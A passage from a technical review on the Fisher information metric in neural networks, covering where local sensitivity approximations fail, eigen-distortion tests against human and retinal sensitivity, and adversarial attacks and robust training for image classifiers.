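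The activations have too many dimensions to estimate their distribution directly, so Weimar and colleagues used a lower bound on the Fisher information that requires only the mean and covariance. They tightened the bound by passing the data through random nonlinear functions. Before training, the network lost much of the information between input and output. After training, about 80% of the information in the images reached the output, compared with nearly all of it for simulated images with Gaussian noise.

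This F has a clear physical meaning, but it concerns one known quantity and does not rank directions in pixel space. If one tries to construct a pixel-space metric from the same kind of noise, the ranking largely disappears. Suppose each pixel has independent noise of variance σ² and the layer is linear, with a full-rank Jacobian D and no more units than pixels. The layer's noise covariance is then σ²DDᵀ, so

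F = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D/σ²

The matrix Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D is a projection, so every nonzero eigenvalue of F equals 1/σ². The eigenvalues are equal because the network amplifies the pixel noise exactly as much as the signal. F therefore shows which directions the layer discards, but it does not rank the directions the layer keeps.

The output metric works without added noise only because it treats the class label as a random draw. If the network always chooses the most probable class, the label is deterministic, and F is zero everywhere except at the decision boundaries, where it is undefined.

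### When the slope changes within one noise width

Weimar and colleagues found that the missing 20% depended on the range of positions in the training data. More information reached the output as the range narrowed, and the gap disappeared with only the three central positions. They attribute the gap to Fisher information using only the first derivative of the log-likelihood, when higher derivatives also matter over a wide range. F in pixel space has the same limitation, and one can calculate how serious it is for a single unit with noise σ.

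A step δ in the input changes the response from f(x) to

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)δ + ½f″(x)δ²

F uses only the linear term. According to F, the smallest detectable step is the one for which this term equals one standard deviation of the noise, so δ = σ/|f′|. For F to describe that step accurately, the quadratic term must be much smaller than the linear one. Dividing one by the other and substituting for δ gives the condition

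|f″|σ/(2f′²) ≪ 1

The slope appears squared in the denominator, so the condition fails most easily where the response is nearly flat. Less noise makes the condition easier to meet, because F then has to describe only a smaller step. In a deterministic network, the researcher chooses σ and can meet the condition wherever f′ is nonzero by making σ small enough. But F may then describe steps far smaller than any difference between real inputs.

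The second derivative can also be zero while later terms in the expansion are large, so the ratio for the nth derivative, |f⁽ⁿ⁾|σⁿ⁻¹/(n!|f′|ⁿ), should be small for every n ≥ 2. For an input with many components, the same test applies along each direction.

### A ripple that dominates the metric

Consider a unit with two inputs, noise of σ = 0.1 and the response

f(x, y) = x + 0.01 sin(1000y)

The second term is a small, rapid oscillation that changes the response by at most 0.02, a fifth of the noise standard deviation. An observer who knows x and has to choose between the two values of y whose responses differ most is right only about 54% of the time.

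At y = 0, however, the slope is 1 along x and 10 along y. This gives

F = [100 1,000; 1,000 10,000]

The top eigenvector is (1, 10), which lies almost along y, and its eigenvalue is 10,100. F predicts a detection threshold of 0.01 for y, a tenth of the threshold for x. But a step of 0.01 in y changes the response by −0.005, not by the 0.1 that the linear approximation predicts, because the step covers more than one and a half periods of the ripple.

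The curvature condition does not detect this problem because the ripple is steepest at y = 0, where its second derivative, and therefore the ratio, is zero. The third derivative there is −10⁷, and the corresponding ratio is about 17.

Rescaling the inputs by their variance, as in the generalised eigenproblem, doesn't help if x and y vary equally. Averaging F over many inputs doesn't help either, because the squared slope averages 50 along y and 1 along x, so the averaged matrix still ranks y first. The error disappears only if one measures the effect of larger steps, which is the idea behind averaging sensitivity over many scales.

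Such ripples can have almost no effect on a classifier's performance. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient by an amount proportional to mε. With a small ε and a large enough m, two classifiers can make nearly identical predictions but have very different gradients.

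They also describe adding the same function g(x) to every logit. This leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the output metric, unchanged, but it can make the gradient of each logit almost anything. As a result, g can dominate a representation metric computed from the logits assuming equal noise on each logit.

### A saturated unit

The opposite error occurs where a response has levelled off. Suppose a unit computes f(x) = tanh(10x), again with σ = 0.1. At x = 0.5 the response is 0.9999 and the slope is 0.0018, so F is 0.00033 and the predicted detection threshold is 1/√F, or about 55. But a step of −1 moves the unit to its other plateau, and the response falls by 2, which is 20 standard deviations of the noise.

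Here the curvature condition does indicate a problem, with a ratio of about 550. The actual threshold depends on the direction of the step. A step of about −0.35 lowers the response by one noise standard deviation, but no positive step is detectable because the response can't rise by more than 0.0001. F assigns the same sensitivity to δ and −δ, so rescaling it can't describe both cases.

If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the response carries about 1.6 bits. The small-noise formula gives about −7 bits because, at most inputs, the unit is close to a plateau, where log F is very negative. Plateaus also occur in the activations of language models.

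### ReLU kinks and folds

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region of input space in which D is constant, so if the noise is equal and fixed, F is constant there too. F can jump where a unit switches on or off, so it isn't strictly a Riemannian metric.

Inside a region, every derivative of f above the first is zero, so all the ratios are zero whenever the slope isn't. F can still be wrong, because a step may cross into another region. This can happen when the predicted threshold σ/|f′| is larger than the distance to the nearest kink. For a unit that computes ReLU(x) with σ = 0.1, F is 100 at x = 0.01 but zero at x = −0.01, so no step from x = −0.01 should be detectable. Yet a step of 1 from there changes the response by 0.99, or almost 10 standard deviations.

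The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Two ReLU units can compute 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Ten such layers in sequence divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. With noise of σ = 0.1 added to the output, the discrimination threshold predicted from F is about 0.0001, a tenth of the width of a piece. Away from the points where the slope changes sign, F correctly describes how well close neighbours can be told apart.

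But each response now fits many separate inputs, as with Bethge's sawtooth neuron, and the number of these inputs doubles with each folding layer. If the inputs are spread evenly over the range, the response carries about 1.5 bits at every depth, while the small-noise formula's estimate rises from 1.3 bits with no folding layers to 11.3 bits with ten.

### How quickly gradients change between inputs

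These examples don't show how networks usually behave. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) reports an early measurement on untrained ReLU networks with random weights. The networks had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

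They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ in a plain network of L layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes at a given input only if every unit on it is active. At typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so each layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After 24 layers, the correlation is about 0.00000006. In an untrained network with many inputs and a single output, the top eigenvector of F is parallel to the gradient, so the top eigenvectors at two typical inputs would be nearly perpendicular.

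The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which connections skip over layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, it falls only as 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 when each layer makes only a small change to its input, and 0.1 without that restriction.

These results apply only at initialisation, and the researchers expected training to reduce the problem. Later work on trained networks partly supports this. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found magnification near class boundaries in a 34-layer network, which could not have appeared if gradient size had varied from input to input like white noise.

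Srinivas and Fleuret tested how well a network's gradients predict the effect of larger changes to the input. They used 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. If the gradients identify unimportant pixels correctly, accuracy should stay high.

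Training a second network with a penalty on large gradients lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%, but the second network's gradients identified unimportant pixels for the first network better than the first network's own gradients did. The first network's own derivatives, though exact for infinitesimal steps, were therefore not the best available guide to how it responded when whole pixels changed.

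### Gradients away from the data

Training controls a network's outputs only at the training inputs. Suppose a linear network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is zero in every training example. Changing w₂ doesn't affect the training loss, so w₂ keeps its initial value. If training sets w₁ to 1 and w₂ started at 5, the top eigenvector of F lies mostly along x₂, a direction in which the training data never vary.

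In this example, the inputs have zero variance along x₂, so the generalised eigenproblem gives x₂ no weight. That remedy is less reliable when the data manifold is curved. If the data are spread evenly around a circle, their covariance is the same in every direction. But near any one point, the data vary only along the circle, and the network's sensitivity to movement towards or away from the centre can still dominate F.

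Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured this kind of sensitivity in image classifiers. They trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used it to estimate the directions along the data manifold at each image. They made random changes of a fixed size, either along the manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the class probabilities changed. Ordinary 18-layer residual networks were more sensitive to changes perpendicular to the manifold.

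This comparison understates how much of the gradient can point away from the data. Suppose the manifold has 100 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. If the network were equally sensitive, on average, to directions on the manifold and directions perpendicular to it, 97% of the gradient's squared length would be perpendicular, because 2,972 of the 3,072 dimensions are. The perpendicular share would then be even larger in ordinary networks. The result depends on how well the autoencoder estimates the manifold, but the imbalance in dimensions remains even if that estimate is somewhat wrong.

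Robust training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input, reversed the pattern. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the training, sensitivity perpendicular to the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. At intermediate strengths, the networks were still accurate, and their gradients looked most like the image changes that a separate generative model associated with each class. At higher strengths, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

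Directions along the data manifold, such as changes in the background of a photograph, can also be irrelevant to the class. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier contain only the part of the image that helps identify the class. To test trained networks, they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and robust training made the difference much larger.

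## Tests of the eigenvectors on human observers and retinal neurons

If a network resembles the human visual system, its Fisher matrix should predict which image changes people notice. People should easily see a small change along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but only a much larger change along the one with the smallest. Berardino and colleagues called these two changes eigen-distortions and measured how well people could see them.

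### The threshold-ratio score

The Cramér-Rao bound implies that the detection threshold along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is at least β/√λ, where β depends on the noise and the task. The noise level of a deterministic network is arbitrary, so the bound can't predict individual thresholds. But β cancels in the ratio of the bounds for the eigenvectors with the smallest and largest eigenvalues, λ_min and λ_max. If human thresholds exceed the bound by the same factor along both eigenvectors, the ratio of those thresholds should be √(λ_max/λ_min).

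The experiments used six photographs. In each trial, an observer saw a photograph and a distorted copy of it for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials at different strengths, the researchers estimated the threshold T as the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time. A model's score is

D = average of ln(T_least/T_most)

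over all images and observers. T_least is the threshold for the distortion that the model predicts to be least noticeable, and T_most is the threshold for the one it predicts to be most noticeable. If people need 20 times as much of the first as of the second, D is 3.0. If they see both equally well, D is zero.

D depends on the model's two extreme eigenvectors but not on its eigenvalues. Suppose an observer's thresholds follow the ellipse in the earlier two-pixel example, at 0.25 for brightening both pixels equally and 1 for brightening one while darkening the other equally. A model whose extreme eigenvectors are these two directions, in the right order, scores ln 4 = 1.39, the highest possible for this observer, even if its eigenvalues are nearly equal. A model with eigenvectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2) scores 0.88, and one whose eigenvectors are the individual pixels scores zero. A high score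 therefore doesn't show that a model predicts the size of thresholds correctly, or that it is right about the directions between the two extremes.

### Early and late layers of VGG16

Ten observers viewed eigen-distortions from six layers of VGG16, an image-recognition network. The early layers predicted human sensitivity moderately well, especially the first and third of the six. The last three layers did worse. The distortions they predicted to be most noticeable were easier for people to see than those from the early layers, as they should be in a better model. But the distortions they predicted to be least noticeable were generally easier to see too, which lowered the score.

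Berardino and colleagues suggest that training for object recognition may have made the deep layers insensitive to changes that people can see, or that the architecture discards those changes. The sixth layer has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable is an arbitrary null direction, which probably looks like visible noise. The fourth and fifth layers have more outputs than pixels, so the number of outputs alone doesn't explain their low scores. Inactive ReLU units could still create null directions there.

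### Good ratings, poor eigenvectors

The second experiment, with 19 observers, tested models that Berardino and colleagues had trained on TID-2008, a database of distorted images with human ratings of how distorted they look. Each model predicted a rating from the Euclidean distance between its responses to the original and the distorted image.

One model was a generic four-layer convolutional network. Another, VGG-IQA, combined the layers of VGG16 using 13 trained weights. The On-Off model was based on the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It had two channels, one for spots brighter than their surroundings and one for darker spots. Each channel divided its responses by the local brightness and then by the local contrast, an operation called gain control. Three simpler versions left out some of these parts.

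| Model | Trained parameters | Correlation with held-out ratings | Eigen-distortion result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 436,908 | 0.86 | Below the early VGG16 layers |
| VGG-IQA | 13 | 0.84 | Below the early VGG16 layers |
| On-Off | 12 | 0.82 | Best of all |
| One channel, both gain controls (LGG) | 6 | 0.83 | Above every VGG16 layer |
| One channel, brightness gain control only (LG) | 4 | 0.74 | Above every VGG16 layer |
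| One channel, no gain control (LN) | 2 | 0.66 | Lowest of the four LGN models |

The generic network, VGG-IQA and the On-Off model predicted the ratings almost equally well, but people's thresholds for the three models' eigen-distortions were very different. The LG model predicted ratings much less accurately than the generic network but had better eigen-distortions.

The likely reason is that ratings constrain a model only for the kinds of distortion in the database. Suppose people rate 1,000 distorted copies of an image with 50,000 pixels. These distortions span at most 1,000 dimensions, so the ratings barely constrain the model's sensitivity in the other 49,000, and held-out ratings from the same database don't reveal errors there. But the search for an eigenvector covers all 50,000 dimensions and returns the most extreme direction. If a model is accurate in every direction except one,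 where it greatly overestimates human sensitivity, that direction can become its top eigenvector.

Berardino and colleagues conclude that the biological structure of the LGN models strongly constrains them, which helps them generalise. The number of trained parameters matters less than what they control. VGG-IQA has only 13 trained parameters, but they weight the layers of a very large network already trained for object recognition. Architecture also has a strong effect when the training data come from neurons. Azeglio and colleagues found that it influenced the leading eigenvectors of deep models of monkey visual cortex more than the recordings did.

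### Generalised eigen-distortions for two models

Two models can share their extreme eigenvectors and still disagree about other directions. Measuring human thresholds in every direction would settle the matter, but Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, estimate that this would take about 10,000 hours per person for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, even if human sensitivity had only 30 dimensions. They propose testing only the directions on which two models disagree most. For models A and B, these generalised eigen-distortions are the changes ε that maximise and minimise

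εᵀF_A ε / εᵀF_B ε

These directions solve F_A ε = λF_B ε. This is the generalised eigenproblem from earlier, with the second model's matrix in place of the inverse covariance of the inputs. When both matrices are invertible, Zhou and colleagues use their inverses, which describe thresholds instead of sensitivities and generally give different directions.

An experiment then needs only one trial per image. The observer sees the original and two changed versions, one with the change that A is relatively more sensitive to and one with the change that B is relatively more sensitive to. If the observer notices the first change more easily, the result favors A.

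This rule can choose the wrong model. Suppose A predicts thresholds of 1 for the first change and 10 for the second, while B predicts 2 and 5. Both models predict that the first change is easier to see. An observer whose thresholds match B's predictions will find the first change more noticeable, and the test will favour A. Measuring the two thresholds would avoid this error.

The problem doesn't arise in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with human participants. They compared two autoencoders with one hidden layer each, trained on MNIST digits. One had an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and the other had an L2 penalty, which mainly discourages large weights. Both Fisher matrices had many null directions, so the researchers chose each change from the null space of one model and made it as detectable as possible for the other. The two models therefore made opposite predictions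 about which change was more noticeable. On 200 digits, the two participants' judgements matched the L1 model's predictions 78% and 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The L2 model reconstructed the digits slightly more accurately, though, with an average error of 0.012 compared with 0.017. The participants judged only which change was more noticeable, so the experiment didn't measure thresholds.

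For colour vision, the researchers could use the thresholds that MacAdam had already measured, which took 25,000 trials per observer. They compared two models of the eye's colour receptors that differed only in their noise. The model with Poisson noise tended to get the tilt of MacAdam's threshold ellipses wrong for greens and yellows, and the one with constant Gaussian noise did so for purples and reds. Combining the two kinds of noise gave a better fit to the same data, which is not surprising because the combined model includes both original models as special cases. Comparing the original two models with a new observer would need only 25 trials, or about three minutes.

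### Principal distortions for many models

With four models, eigen-distortions require eight threshold measurements per image, and generalised eigen-distortions require 12, two for each of the six pairs. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, need only two, however many models there are. For model n, let d_n(ε) = √(εᵀF_n ε) be its sensitivity to a change ε. The principal distortions are the two changes, ε₁ and ε₂, that maximise the variance across models of

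log [d_n(ε₁)/d_n(ε₂)]

Multiplying a model's Fisher matrix by a constant changes both sensitivities by the same factor, so the arbitrary noise level cancels in their ratio. With two models, the method gives the generalised eigen-distortions of F_A and F_B. With more than two, an experimenter could measure a person's thresholds for ε₁ and ε₂, discard the models whose ratios are furthest from the person's, and compute a new pair of distortions for the remaining models.

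The researchers have not yet measured such thresholds. They computed principal distortions for Berardino and colleagues' four LGN models and scaled each pair so that one model was equally sensitive to both changes. If that model matches human vision, both changes should look equally strong. When the researchers looked at the images themselves, they could see both changes in the pairs scaled for the full On-Off model and for the simplest model, LN. In the pairs scaled for LG and LGG, one change was obvious and the other invisible. On-Off's good result agrees with the earlier thresholds, but LN's does not, since LN had done worst of the four on eigen-distortions. A model can evidently do well on one pair of directions and poorly on another, so neither test ranks the models by overall similarity to human vision.

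The same method revealed differences between AlexNet and ResNet50, two large image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet's layers were relatively more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50's to changes in smooth areas. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights. To check whether it depended on the main object, they blurred either the foreground or the background. AlexNet's distortion moved to whichever part remained sharp, so the difference depended on fine detail rather than on the main object.

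The principal distortions still separated AlexNet from ResNet50 when the researchers included versions of both networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs to make networks rely more on shape. When they included networks that had undergone adversarial training, a form of robust training that uses deliberately misleading images, the distortions instead separated the robust networks from the ordinary ones, whatever their architecture. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to patterns that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour or shading around edges.

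These comparisons have the same limits as the eigenvectors. Feather and colleagues caution that the predictions are guaranteed only for extremely small changes and that the assumed Gaussian noise is not typical of neurons.

### A model of the retina with fitted noise

In *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, Ding, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted the noise to recordings from salamander ganglion cells, the neurons that send the retina's output to the brain. They made the recordings while showing the retinas jittering natural images. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the cells' average firing rates, then froze its weights and added noise. The noise was independent and Gaussian in the image and the first two layers, and binomial in each ganglion cell's spike count. The early noise passes through the same connections as the signal, so it produces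 correlated noise in the output.

For each image sequence, the researchers ran the noisy model thousands of times to estimate the covariance Σ, then computed F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D. They proved that the top eigenvectors are combinations of the gradients of the individual cells' responses, since any change perpendicular to all the gradients is in the null space of F. This let them work in a much smaller space than that of all possible image sequences.

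The model's predicted firing rates correlated with the recorded rates at 0.70 to 0.80. The model also reproduced the variability of single cells and the correlations between pairs of cells. The researchers had chosen the noise levels partly to match the correlations between cells, so the model did not predict these independently. Still, three noise levels, one for the image and one for each of the first two layers, were enough to reproduce the correlated noise of many pairs.

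The most detectable change varied greatly between images. It was usually confined to a small region and sometimes fell on the most prominent feature of the image. Because the largest eigenvalues were often similar, the researchers displayed the sparsest pattern they could make from the top five eigenvectors. This makes the size of the patterns harder to interpret because it favours small regions, although the locality of the convolutional filters also contributes. Their position is harder to interpret too, because central pixels affect more of the model's output units and so the patterns tended to lie near the centre.

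Image noise could partly explain why the eigenvalues are similar, since a linear network with only pixel noise has equal nonzero eigenvalues. Consistent with this mechanism, the most detectable response changes tended to lie along the directions in which the responses were noisiest. When the researchers shuffled the simulated trials, which removes correlations between cells but keeps each cell's noise, detection improved for every population size. They conclude that correlated noise limits the information the retina sends. But the result persisted in versions of the model that fitted the recorded correlations poorly, so it may be a general property of feedforward networks with noise in their early layers.

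The first study searched for eigenvectors among all possible image changes, most of which never occur in nature. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (Ding, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with recordings from five animals, used a generative model of natural images to estimate which small changes are natural. Removing the unnatural part of the top eigenvector changed it little, and natural changes were on average easier to detect than random ones. Ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, are more sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold.

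Spatial frequency, the mix of coarse and fine detail, might explain most of the retina's preference for natural changes. The results were very similar when the researchers kept only the spatial frequencies of natural changes and randomised everything else. Natural changes contain more coarse detail than random ones, and a cell that sums light over an area responds better to coarse patterns.

They also found that the order of the eigenvectors by detectability stayed the same for larger changes, which suggests that F is not misleading about this model as it can be for strongly nonlinear networks. But all these results come from the fitted model, and neither study showed the eigenvectors to a retina to test whether its cells responded as predicted.

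### Measuring the sensitivity of a living retina

Ferrari, Gardella and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization*, came closer to such a test. They recorded 60 ganglion cells in a rat retina while a bar moved along one of two reference paths, and altered a 320-millisecond stretch of the path using 16 shapes of alteration. After each trial, a computer estimated how well the recorded responses distinguished the altered path from the original and adjusted the size of the next alteration. Discrimination reached 76% correct at about 19 micrometres for the average shape, and at about 15 to 36 micrometres for individual shapes.

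To compute F, the researchers fitted a model in which small alterations have a linear effect on the log-probability of the responses. Across shapes and paths, the sensitivity predicted from F had a correlation of 0.82 with the measured sensitivity but was always higher than it. Simulations with the same amount of data produced a similar gap, so the researchers attribute most of it to the limited number of trials. The linear model was accurate for alterations of up to 60 micrometres, well above the thresholds. For this retina and stimulus, F was therefore still useful for the smallest changes that the cells could signal.

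However, the researchers fitted the model to responses to the same 16 shapes, so the comparison doesn't show how well F predicts sensitivity in new directions. They had also chosen the shapes in advance instead of using eigenvectors, and the highest threshold among the shapes was only 2.3 times the lowest. The eigenvectors of F are a harder test because the model makes its most extreme predictions in those directions, and errors in the model can determine which directions those are.

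### Human vision and the network's own features

*MAME* (2025), a study of different images that look the same to people, describes eigen-distortions and principal distortions as tools for finding models whose local sensitivity is closer to human perception. Finding the features a network uses is a different task. If people can't see a change along a network's top eigenvector, the network is a poor model of human vision, but the eigenvector can still describe the network correctly. Likewise, a change in the null space of VGG16's sixth layer has no first-order effect on that layer, even if people can see the change clearly.

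A good match with human vision doesn't show that a network uses its top eigenvectors. The On-Off model matched people's thresholds best, but it makes no decisions, such as recognising objects, in which it could use them.

Feather and colleagues ran one test on the networks' own decisions. They added the principal distortions for AlexNet and ResNet50 to 72 photographs and recorded how often each network changed its answer. Each distortion mainly changed the answers of the network that was more sensitive to it. The researchers had computed the distortions from layers before the final classification, so this result shows that the difference in sensitivity carried through to the output. But they chose the distortions by searching all possible pixel changes for the largest disagreement between the networks, so the test doesn't show whether real photographs differ enough along those directions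 to affect either network's answers.

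## Whether the eigenvectors matter for a network's outputs

Among all sufficiently small input steps of equal length, a step along the output metric's top eigenvector by definition changes a classifier's predicted probabilities the most, as measured by KL divergence. This isn't guaranteed for a hidden layer's top eigenvector, because later layers may remove the change. Even for the output metric, there is no guarantee that a larger step along the top eigenvector changes the predicted class or that real images differ along that direction.

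### The top eigenvector as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The simplest attacks take one step along the gradient of the loss. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) instead stepped along the top eigenvector of the output metric. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they chose the sign that increased the loss.

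With two classes, the eigenvector and gradient attacks are identical, because the top eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the logit difference. With more classes, they are often close. If class 1 has most of the probability and class 2 has most of the rest, both directions depend mainly on ∇z₂ − ∇z₁. Results from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. They searched for the shortest step in each direction that made the network misclassify the input. On MNIST, the average length was 1.80 for the eigenvector and 2.11 for the gradient. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 (1.06 and 1.11) and almost disappeared on ImageNet (0.47 and 0.48).

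Neither direction is always the shortest route to a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Near this input, the logit of class 1 is constant, the logit of class 2 rises by 1 per unit of x₁, and the logit of class 3 rises by 5 per unit of x₂. F then has eigenvalues of about 0.089 and 0.025, with eigenvectors almost exactly along x₁ and x₂ respectively. But class 3 overtakes class 1 after a step of 1.4 along x₂, while class 2 needs a step of 2.2 along x₁. F multiplies each class's squared logit slope by roughly its current probability, so it gives little weight to a class that is very unlikely now but would quickly become likely.

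### What a large eigenvalue predicts

Zhao and colleagues also used 800 images to compare the largest eigenvalue with the length of the shortest step that fooled the network. That length fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. They interpret the eigenvalue as a measure of local vulnerability.

Differences in confidence alone would produce the same pattern. With two classes and a logit difference s that changes linearly, the distance to the decision boundary is s/|∇s|. The eigenvalue is p₁p₂|∇s|², and for confident predictions p₁p₂ is close to e⁻ˢ. If |∇s| is the same for every image, the distance therefore falls linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rises. For example, with |∇s| = 4, an image with s = 2 has an eigenvalue of 1.7 and lies 0.5 from the boundary, while an image with s = 6 has an eigenvalue of 0.04 and lies 1.5 away. The eigenvalue adds information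 beyond confidence only if |∇s| differs between images.

The same issue affects using eigenvalues to detect attacks. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise adversarial images from their 20 largest eigenvalues. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so at most nine of those eigenvalues can be nonzero. The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random unaltered or merely noisy one, was between 0.93 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. But a short adversarial step often stops just past a decision boundary, where the network is unsure and F is large. The experiment compared the detector only with methods based on density estimates and Bayesian uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the eigenvalues work better than the network's own confidence.

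Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, also detected attacks, but they used the trace of the weights' Fisher matrix and its value along one chosen direction, not its eigenvectors. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.94 on MNIST and 0.77 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10. These results show that adversarial images are unusual for the trained weights, but are not evidence about the input-space eigenvectors.

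Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, training networks on ordinary images together with copies altered according to the top eigenvector. They also tried a multi-step gradient attack that maximised the sum of the usual loss and the KL divergence from the original prediction. The table compares both methods with four earlier ones for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack and CW are standard attacks.

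| Attack used in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under CW | Median largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.4% | 46.2% | 0.144 |
| MIFGSM | 64.1% | 51.0% | 0.226 |
| PIFGSM | 64.2% | 48.4% | 0.133 |
| TRADES | 64.9% | 48.7% | 0.301 |
| Loss plus KL divergence | 70.2% | 60.3% | 0.113 |
| Top Fisher eigenvector | 70.5% | 55.3% | 0.029 |

Training on the eigenvector lowered the largest eigenvalue, as intended, and made the network more robust than those trained with the four earlier methods. But across the table, the eigenvalue does not predict robustness well. TRADES has both the largest eigenvalue and the best AutoAttack accuracy of the four earlier methods. The eigenvalues in the last two rows differ by a factor of four, but the AutoAttack accuracies are nearly equal, and the network with the larger eigenvalue does better under CW.

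Wei and colleagues also changed every pixel by the same amount, using the eigenvector only to decide whether to raise or lower each one. The resulting step therefore points in a different direction from the eigenvector, about 37 degrees away if the eigenvector's entries are distributed like Gaussian noise. Their published algorithm doesn't choose the eigenvector's sign, so some alterations may have made the correct class more likely.

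The method worked less well on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the training methods did worse on this architecture. The Fisher direction was also less stable there than in the convolutional networks, and the size of the loss gradient varied more between batches of images.

### Noise or predictive features

Adversarial directions often look like noise to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of them are patterns that help predict the class but that people don't use, rather than accidents of a particular network. They call such a pattern a non-robust feature, because a small change to the image can reverse what the pattern indicates.

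A classifier with the best possible accuracy can depend on such a feature. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two inputs vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Either input alone allows 84% accuracy, and both together allow 92%. The best classifier has a logit difference of

s = 2x₁ + 20x₂

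The top eigenvector of the output metric is therefore (1, 10), which points almost entirely along x₂, although the two inputs are equally informative. A step of 0.2 along this eigenvector from the centre of the first class reaches the decision boundary, even though the two class centres are 2 apart. The classifier is vulnerable to such a small step because the information in x₂ is on a small scale.

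In this example, x₂ also affects the output when it changes by a realistic amount. Replacing the typical x₂ of one class with that of the other lowers s from 4 to 0, just as replacing x₁ does. Measuring steps relative to the spread of the data, using the generalised eigenproblem, changes the top direction to (1, 0.1), which points from one class centre to the other and so describes how the classes differ. The ordinary eigenvector instead gives an efficient way to change the classifier's answer.

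Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes of this kind and attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between the metric that suits the data and the Euclidean distance used to limit the attack. They derive a formula for how robust training changes the learned variances. For one attack strength, the formula gives variances of about 1.19 and 0.14 in the example, instead of the true values of 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then proportional to (0.84, 0.73) instead of (1, 10), so the classifier relies much less on x₂.

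Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes to real images contain predictive features. They altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. When they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%.

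Several replies questioned this interpretation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the altered images can also contain some features that survive small changes. Ilyas and colleagues responded that the version with fixed wrong labels controls for this, because those features would lower accuracy in that version. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on a completely mislabelled dataset without altering the images, and the network still generalised to the original test set. Wallace concluded that the main experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors.

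Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without useful features by searching for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, these changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a new one 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new examples, accuracy on the original test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary attack.

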